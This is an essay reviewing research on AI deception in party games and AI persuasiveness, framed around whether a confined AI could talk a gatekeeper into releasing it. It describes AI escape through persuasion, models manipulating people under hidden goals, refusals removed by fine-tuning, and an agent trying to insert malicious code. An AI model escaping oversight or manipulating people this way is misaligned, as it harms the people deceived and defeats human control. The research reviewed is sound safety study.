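Researchers can easily compare many models using party games, because a game has rules and a winner. In The Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a clue, and the group then discusses who the Chameleon might be. A good clue shows the other players that you know the word without giving it away. If the word is "sleet", "cold" is a safer clue than "icy rain".

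*SocialGym* (2026) had ten models play this and other games. Small models leaked the secret word earlier and more often than large ones. Five of the ten sometimes gave the word itself as their clue, and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model named, did so in every game. In Spyfall, a similar game about a secret location, six models stated the location outright in 19 to 82 per cent of the games in which they were supposed to protect it.

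Larger models were also better at spotting enemies. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions while hidden spies try to get onto them. Picking at random would put a spy on the team 79 per cent of the time. OpenAI's three models included a spy in 43 to 53 per cent of the teams they proposed, while most models with freely downloadable weights stayed close to chance.

These differences support the view that social play improves with general capability, though unevenly. Even the strongest models in *SocialGym* could keep the secret when choosing a clue, but often gave it away during the discussion when they explained why they suspected someone. A confined AI with hidden plans would have to avoid this mistake in every conversation.

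Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu found a similar imbalance. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy at UT Austin, 2025) reports that models playing the Chameleon guessed the secret word about 87 per cent of the time, while models on the other side performed poorly because they revealed too much. Their hints made the word easier to guess, so the 87 per cent rate is weaker evidence of how well the models would do against discreet opponents.

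In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and must persuade the rest that they are innocent. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and Vats (2026) had language models play the game. They then gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of these games and of games between people, and asked it to identify the mafia. It did worse on the language models' games, and Kao and Vats conclude that language models blend in better than people and so deceive more effectively.

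A human detective might have done better than GPT-4-Turbo, though. Language models tend to write in a similar style whatever their role, which could make guilty and innocent players hard to tell apart even if the guilty ones don't lie skilfully. GPT-4-Turbo may also be worse than people at noticing when something sounds wrong in machine-written text. A game where people have to catch the AI would provide stronger evidence.

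The best-known contest of that kind took place in 2022, when Meta entered a system called Cicero in an anonymous online league for the board game Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises that nobody enforces, and then all move at the same time. Cicero played 40 games against people who did not know they were facing an AI. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

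Cicero combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program that predicted what each player would do and chose moves accordingly. It performed very well in a social game without the broad ability of today's models. It is less certain that this performance amounts to social skill. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues arranged further games in 2024 and found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy on the board and was still worse than people at deception and persuasion.

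Language models without a planning program of this sort have done badly in So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues invented in 1950. Players capture one another's chips and can survive only by making agreements that the eventual winner has to break. Humans won 88.4 per cent of their games against language models, while a person playing three equally good opponents would win about 25 per cent.

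The models could write persuasive messages, but this evidently did not protect them from people who knew when to betray an ally. However, So Long Sucker also requires players to track piles of chips and think several moves ahead, so the win rate alone does not show whether the models trusted people too readily or played their chips badly.

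## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

Party games and board games mix persuasion with strategy, so researchers have also measured persuasion by itself. In a typical experiment, people give their opinion on a question, discuss it in writing with an AI or another person, and then give their opinion again. Experiments up to early 2025 found that language models and people were about equally persuasive on average. By 2026 the best AI systems were clearly more persuasive than people, even champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

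These results are the most direct support so far for Premise 4, that a confined AI would have enough social skill to persuade a gatekeeper. They don't show that the AI would succeed, because the people in the experiments weren't guarding anything.

### From parity to a small lead

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people held ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each participant a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

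GPT-4 did best when it had the personal details. Compared with a human opponent who lacked them, it raised the odds of a participant ending in greater agreement by 81 per cent. At odds of 1.81 to 1, the AI did better than the human in about 64 per cent of the cases where the two did not do equally well (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 16 per cent lower to 77 per cent higher, so it may have been no more persuasive than the human.

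The 2025 article also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal details than without them, and that the difference was statistically significant. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. GPT-4 was still more persuasive with the details, but the corrected difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

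The format made persuasion difficult for both people and GPT-4. Participants had to argue for their own side throughout, and they tended to finish more attached to it than before, except when they faced GPT-4 with access to their personal details. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which later experiments suggest made it less persuasive.

The human opponents had no financial reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, fixed this by paying human persuaders for success and their listeners for accuracy. The listeners took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, and for each question the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

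Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 per cent of the time when it was a person. They would have chosen some of those answers anyway, so a better comparison is with people who took the quiz alone, who got 70 per cent right. Scores rose to 82 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and 78 per cent when a person did. They fell to 55 per cent when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 62 per cent when a person did. Claude's arguments for wrong answers therefore lowered scores by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders' did.

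Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on. It began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude. After Claude had argued against a right answer and they had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of it, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Resisting a human persuader in this way made no significant difference to how often they followed that person later.

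In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 did not differ significantly from human persuaders overall, though it was better than they were at arguing for wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than the result for Claude because Liu and colleagues had to compare DeepSeek with the people from their first experiment.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debates with GPT-4 and the quiz with Claude. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09. With a difference of 0.02, a randomly chosen person who had heard from an AI would have been persuaded more than one who had heard from a human only about 50.6 per cent of the time.

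Results varied between the studies far more than chance would explain. The model, the topic and the format (one message or a conversation) did not explain this individually, but together they explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies. In that combined analysis, AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages. However, Hölbling and colleagues estimated six numbers from only twelve results, and they warn that such a close fit may be due to chance. In the same analysis, GPT-3 models also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

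Averages like this become outdated quickly. Five of the twelve results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, seven came from single messages, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The finding of parity fairly summarized the research at the time, but it was never good evidence of how persuasive a later model would be in a long conversation.

### Champions, canvassers and cash prizes

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested later models against much stronger opponents. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data.

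In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten statements about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a persuader who argued for the statement, and afterward they rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, to separate persuasion from the changes that occur when people answer the same question twice.

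The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, ranging from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told the models to focus on providing information, which had worked best in an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

The weakest human opponents were 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. To find better ones, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament on the same task over three weeks. It had 1,154 contestants, and 87 of the most persuasive went on to face the AI. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

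The elite debaters had the same incentives. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy statements to use, choosing those they expected to argue best, and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The last group were 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

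| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Their effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI's effect was about 13 percentage points, more than two and a half times the effect of ordinary people and about one and a half times that of the debaters. It led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points.

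Expertise helped people only a little. The tournament winners were 2.5 percentage points more persuasive than ordinary people, and some of that may have come from practice and better pay. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners despite their experience. They normally work face to face, and their skills may not transfer well to online chat.

### How to read an average shift

An average effect of 13 pp could reflect small changes in many people or large changes in a few. Everyone could have moved from 40 to 53 on the scale, or 26 people in every hundred could have moved by 50 points while the other 74 did not move.

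Whether a shift matters also depends on where someone starts. A 13-point shift moves a person at 45 from mild opposition to mild support, but leaves a person at 10 firmly opposed. Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, likens a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026).

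In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who began further from its position. It was 8.7 percentage points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. This may be because people who already agree have less room to move, rather than because AI is especially good at persuading opponents.

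### Could anyone keep up with the AI?

A group average might hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately. Ordinary participants had only about eight conversations each and debaters about 18, so anyone could look gifted by chance after meeting a few easily persuaded people. To allow for this, the researchers pulled each person's estimate towards their group's average.

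None of the 318 resulting estimates exceeded the AI's effect, which comes out at 13.9 pp in this analysis. The highest, for one of the debaters, was 9.9 pp. (There are more estimates than people because 43 debaters took part twice.)

Pulling estimates towards an average could hide an exceptional persuader, so the researchers repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three of the 318 persuaders then appeared better than the AI by the usual statistical standard. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such results. The experiment therefore gives no sign that any of these people could beat the AI, although it included too few conversations to identify a rare talent with confidence.

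The 43 returning debaters then tried to learn from the AI that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, they could practise against it, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also look up what the AI would have said in their place at any point in an old transcript.

They changed their style as a result, writing 19 per cent more words per message and making 54 per cent more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. The AI still led them by 4.1 pp. (The matching figure before coaching is 6.0 pp, not the 4.6 pp in the table, because this analysis estimates the AI's effect separately for each experiment.)

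Slowing the AI down worked better. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before replying and told them to keep their messages about as long as the debaters'.

The models were bad at hitting a target word count, so the researchers reset the target each day to correct for earlier errors. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words halfway through the experiment, its new target would be 41, so that the two halves together averaged 51. In the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words per message.

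Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points (pp), with an interval from the AI being 1.7 pp behind to 1.6 pp ahead. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it does not show which mattered more.

Vinge's confined mind escapes because it thinks far faster than its keepers, and writing speed seems to have mattered here too. But even the slowed AI was as persuasive as champion debaters who had spent hours preparing, and about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, so its advantage over most people does not depend on sending them large amounts of text.

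### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it provided more information. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. When they compared human and AI persuaders who made similar numbers of claims, they could no longer detect an advantage for the AI.

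Participants' ratings fit this account. When the researchers slowed the AI, participants rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned less, also by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only about half as much.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

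This is mostly a correlation, and the debaters' results don't fully fit it. After coaching, they made fewer than five claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made about 12 and was only as persuasive as they were. The debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim. They may have chosen better arguments or expressed them better, but they were still less persuasive than the AI at full speed.

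The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and they were 6.0 percentage points less persuasive than the AI's.

Liu and colleagues had instead suggested that Claude succeeded in their quiz because it sounded more certain and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". This can't explain the later result, because the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments used fewer such words than people did.

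### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment tested whether conversations could persuade people to give away money, rather than just change a survey answer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers worked for AppcoUK, which had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

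The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude's lead over the canvassers was therefore 14.7 pence, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated larger amounts. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, though people who have just agreed to give may rate whoever asked them more favorably.

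The experiment shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they think. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that we may learn little about ordinary donations from gifts of less than a pound. Participants were also giving away money that the researchers had only just offered them. Someone deciding whether to give £50 of their own each month has more reason to resist, and a canvasser's experience might be more useful in persuading them.

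### Up to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their statements again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp.

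The donation experiment had no detectable lasting effect. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and again chose how much to give. Those who had talked to Claude gave about as much as those who had talked to a canvasser.

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and an effect of 1.9 percentage points is small. It is still useful evidence that the original change was partly real, because participants who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have little reason to lean the same way months later. Such rapid fading would be a problem for a campaign trying to change how people vote next year, but it matters less when the listener makes an irreversible decision during the conversation.

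### Do the results hold outside the experiments?

All the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss a stranger's views. Many took part several times, although the AI was also ahead in their first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. People who would never sign up for such a conversation might react differently.

The human persuaders also worked under conditions that suited the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by other AI systems, which also stopped people from pasting in passages they had prepared. People could not start typing until their partner had replied. They could not use their voice or face, and they did not know the person they were talking to. The researchers did not test doctors, old friends, experienced negotiators or politicians, any of whom might do much better than a stranger.

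Participants in Salvi and colleagues' debates were not told whether their opponent was an AI, but this may have mattered less than one might expect. They correctly identified GPT-4 about three times in four, and those who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards its side. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or participants may have taken a well-made argument as a sign that a machine had written it.

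Critics of the experiments mostly accept the results but doubt that they hold in the wider world. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, using a broad definition that includes building relationships and shaping mass opinion. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, so if they were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, we should see the effects. This argument is a good reason to doubt that AI is already swinging elections, but it is weaker evidence about private conversations, which may leave no public trace.

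Linch describes a covert field study in which researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. They invented personal histories, and one posed as a victim of rape. People who post there have asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most.

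Simon thinks that persuading people is now easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. The AI itself costs almost nothing to run, but its advantage is much smaller than that would suggest because better arguments do not make it cheaper to find an audience. The difficulty of getting attention would not protect a gatekeeper, whose job is to read what the AI writes.

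## What makes an AI persuasive?

An AI's persuasiveness might depend on its size, whether its developers trained it to persuade, its instructions, what it knows about the listener, and whether people treat an AI differently from a person. Researchers have varied each of these. The biggest gains came from post-training (further training after a language model has learned to predict text) and from instructions to supply facts. Ten times as much computing power helped somewhat less, and information about the listener hardly helped.

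Most of this evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers had 76,977 people in the UK discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. They measured each model's effect in percentage points against a control group, much as the later experiments with debaters did.

The table shows how much each change added to that effect.

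| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 10.6 pp | 1.6 pp |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 pp | 3.5 pp |
| Picking the most persuasive of several drafts, open models | 7.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| The same, commercial models | 9.8 pp | 0.6 pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| Information about the listener | 8.5 pp | 0.4 pp |

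### Size

Training compute, the usual measure of a model's scale, is the number of arithmetic operations used in its initial training. To isolate its effect on persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same basic conversational training to a set of open models, which anyone can download. Among these models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 2.3). Across all the models in the study, the gain was 1.6 points.

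Among commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different and undisclosed ways, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which used an estimated five or six times as much compute, shifted them by 10.5 points, and Grok-3, which used about twelve times as much as GPT-4o, by 9.1.

The clearest comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o that outside estimates put at the same scale. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, apparently because OpenAI had changed the model's post-training. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale alone.

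### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This made them only 0.3 points more persuasive, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The other was selection. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose which one to send. Defenders of Premise 4 imagined a confined AI choosing its messages to a gatekeeper in much the same way.

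Selecting among drafts added 2.3 points to the open models' persuasive effect. It raised the effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much compute to train. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to matter much.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". But the reward model that chose the small Llama model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, a large model. Training the small model to imitate good persuaders increased its persuasiveness much less than using the reward model did.

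In October 2026, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reported almost the opposite pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political questions. Each person read texts from one stage of the model, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts.

In the first stage, the model learned from conspiracy websites. The researchers included this stage because the original model refused to write persuasively, and the conspiracy training overcame the refusals. In the second, it learned to imitate persuasive arguments. The third used preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour whichever of two arguments for the same claim changed people's ratings more.

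The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the first. With a difference that size, a random reader of the second-stage texts would move more than a random reader of the first-stage texts about 58 per cent of the time. The third stage, preference optimisation, added only 0.03 standard deviations. With about 350 readers in the two groups, the true difference could be from about −0.2 to 0.2, so the third stage may have slightly increased or slightly reduced attitude change.

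Imitation may have worked here because the model started out worse. Dalmiere and colleagues compared the imitation-trained model with one that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, whereas the open models in the Science study could already hold an ordinary conversation. The third stage also reused data from the second, so it may have added little.

More strangely, GPT-4's texts moved readers no more than neutral ones, even though GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and details about each reader. In the Science study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o had moved people by 6.1 points. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study and tested short texts instead of conversations. Their work supports the view that targeted training can make a small model more persuasive, but it is weak evidence about which kind of training works best.

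### Facts and personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. A model moved people by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two techniques that campaigners use, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws on personal experience and non-judgemental listening. The success of the factual approach fits the later finding that persuaders who make more checkable claims change more minds.

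Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one, though many people worry that AI will learn about individuals and find the argument that works on each of them. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, trained others on conversations that came with participants' age, gender, politics and similar details, and built a reward model that used all this information.

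Salvi and colleagues' debates seemed to show a much larger benefit from tailoring until the researchers corrected their analysis. Argyle et al. (2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages worked much better than a single generic one, and no clear benefit from conversation. In the Science study, however, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than its written message.

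An AI gains little by tailoring its arguments to the listener if the same facts persuade nearly everyone. However, these experiments measured what a profile adds to a conversation, and an AI without a profile could still read the participant's replies and answer their objections. A short questionnaire is also a poor substitute for months of working with someone.

### The cost in accuracy

Persuasive models tended to be less accurate. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than the older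 one's.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal details would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Such a system would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent would be inaccurate. The average system they tested made 5.6, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear about seven false claims instead of one, but also about sixteen true ones instead of five.

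The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lies help. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

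If AISI is right, a model with more reliable knowledge could be just as persuasive while saying fewer false things. But a larger model is not necessarily more accurate. In one experiment, over 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a much older and smaller model.

### Is persuasion a separate skill?

If a little targeted training improves persuasion more than a large increase in scale does, persuasion is partly a separate skill that a model has to learn. The small Llama model became as persuasive as GPT-4o while remaining far worse at science and mathematics. This counts against inferring Premise 4 from an AI's scientific ability.

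But general capability seems to bring some persuasive ability. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive, although they had no extra training in persuasion. The small Llama model is also an imperfect example of a weak model with strong social skill, because it relied on GPT-4o's judgement.

Defenders of Premise 4 can also reply that newer general models are more persuasive than older ones, even without specific training in persuasion. Two examples are the newer GPT-4o and the commercial models that beat champion debaters. Those commercial models moved people by about 13 points with little more than instructions to provide information, while the average system in the Science study moved them by 9.4. The two studies used different issues, which may explain part of the gap.

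This reply is a good reason not to expect future models to stay at today's level of persuasiveness. It does not show that intelligence itself produces the improvement, because newer models differ from older ones in their post-training as well as their general ability. Developers train assistants to give full, clear and informative answers, and such answers also persuade people. A company could therefore make its model more persuasive without meaning to.

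It would also explain how o3 could persuade people in MindGames without finding out what they wanted. Someone who knows a great deal and explains it well can be convincing without being a good judge of character. An AI good at science would already have much of the knowledge this takes, and its developers would probably teach it to explain its work. Premise 4 could therefore be true of such an AI even if it understood people poorly.

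### Does it help to manipulate?

Facts are a fair means of persuasion when they are accurate and relevant. Researchers at Google DeepMind also tested unfair means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In each country, one study concerned public policy, another investment and the third a choice between two dietary supplements.

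Participants gave their opinion, then either chatted with the AI or read cards with one-sided information. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus. The researchers revealed at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

The AI always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour the riskier fund. It was also instructed to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other. An automated judge searched its replies in the policy studies for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and turning the listener against a group of people.

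When the AI was instructed to manipulate, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one of these techniques, compared with 8.8 per cent when its instructions only gave it a goal. So an AI may manipulate people without being told to, though much less often.

The extra manipulation often made no difference to the result:

- **Public policy:** the AI changed more opinions than the cards did, but about equally often in both conditions.
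- **Investment:** instructions to manipulate made the AI better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards. They did not make it reliably better at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus.
- **Health:** the AI reversed more opinions when told to manipulate. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions.

Some techniques may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it attacked a group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear and guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone.

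Success in one domain did not predict success in another. The AI had its largest effects in investment and its smallest in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it cautious about health, and participants in the health studies found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. But the cards were unusually effective in those studies, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, so the AI was being compared with a stronger alternative.

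Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take another step, even though the conversations strengthened fewer of their opinions.

Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, so they could not show whether the models that are best at persuading investors are also best at persuading patients. Their results do show that one score cannot describe even a single model's persuasiveness. Premise 4 concerns a particular person and a particular decision, and an AI's record with savers or voters may be a poor guide to how persuasive it would be in that case.

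### How people treat an AI

Persuasion also depends on what the listener does. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued for the opposite view. The researchers told some participants that the model was a person.

People who believed they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also contradicted it less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something that cannot change its mind. When people do argue, they think of reasons for what they already believe,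 which makes them harder to persuade.

Other experiments have not found that the AI label helps. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people. It was about equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an expert. Of the people told it was an expert, 21 per cent suspected an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

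In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), the label had the opposite effect. People who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory lost about 7 points of confidence in it on a 100-point scale after talking to what they knew was a chatbot, compared with about 13 points when they thought the same chatbot was a person. Ballot and colleagues found no evidence that one group argued back more than the other. Participants who knew it was a chatbot saw it as less neutral, which seems to explain at least part of the difference.

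Different topics may explain the disagreement. People have little reason to distrust a machine's views on morning exercise, but they may be wary of its views on a vaccine. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* fits this explanation. In its experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

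Even in Tomaino's experiments, the advantage of the AI label shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded. Tomaino reports the same result when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. In both cases, people argued more. The advantage disappeared when participants received a one-way message, because they could not argue with either kind of partner.

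## Would persuasion in experiments carry over to a gatekeeper?

A gatekeeper's job is to refuse unless there is a very good reason not to, and a wrong decision could do great harm. None of the persuasion experiments described so far put anyone in that position, so a forecast has to rely on the most similar cases, such as conspiracy theorists who argued with an AI about their beliefs.

Those cases suggest that an AI could make some gatekeepers doubt their convictions, but that one conversation would probably not get a determined gatekeeper to act on the doubt. An AI that works with people every day has many conversations, though, and even a small chance of success in each can add up to a large chance overall.

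### How a gatekeeper differs from a survey participant

| | Typical participant | Gatekeeper | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve | Has an opinion but no commitment to keep it | Has decided in advance to refuse | Gatekeeper |
| Stakes | Pennies or nothing | A possible disaster, and their own job | Mostly the gatekeeper |
| Training | None | Can study the AI's tactics and follow written rules | Gatekeeper |
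| Time | One conversation, usually under 15 minutes | Months of contact, with time to check claims | Either |
| Colleagues | Decides alone | Can ask others, or may need their consent | Mostly the gatekeeper |
| Suspicion | Often does not know the AI's goal | Knows that the AI may be hostile | Gatekeeper |
| What the AI can offer | Information | Real help with work, health or money | AI |

A gatekeeper can't rely on resolve alone, since several players of AI-box games felt sure they would refuse and then gave in. Training may help more. Reed Orchinik and David Rand reported in 2026 that even a light-touch lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. A gatekeeper could have much more preparation, including practice against similar systems and a list of requests to refuse whatever the argument.

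A gatekeeper can also get help from other people. The AI agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project in 2026 failed after an outsider warned the maintainer, according to SC Media.

Colleagues are a weaker safeguard if the AI can reach them too. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could influence a person's close allies and nearly all the information the person sees. It also argues that people are bad at abandoning beliefs that trusted people around them share. This worry applies more to an AI that a whole company uses than to one confined to a single text channel.

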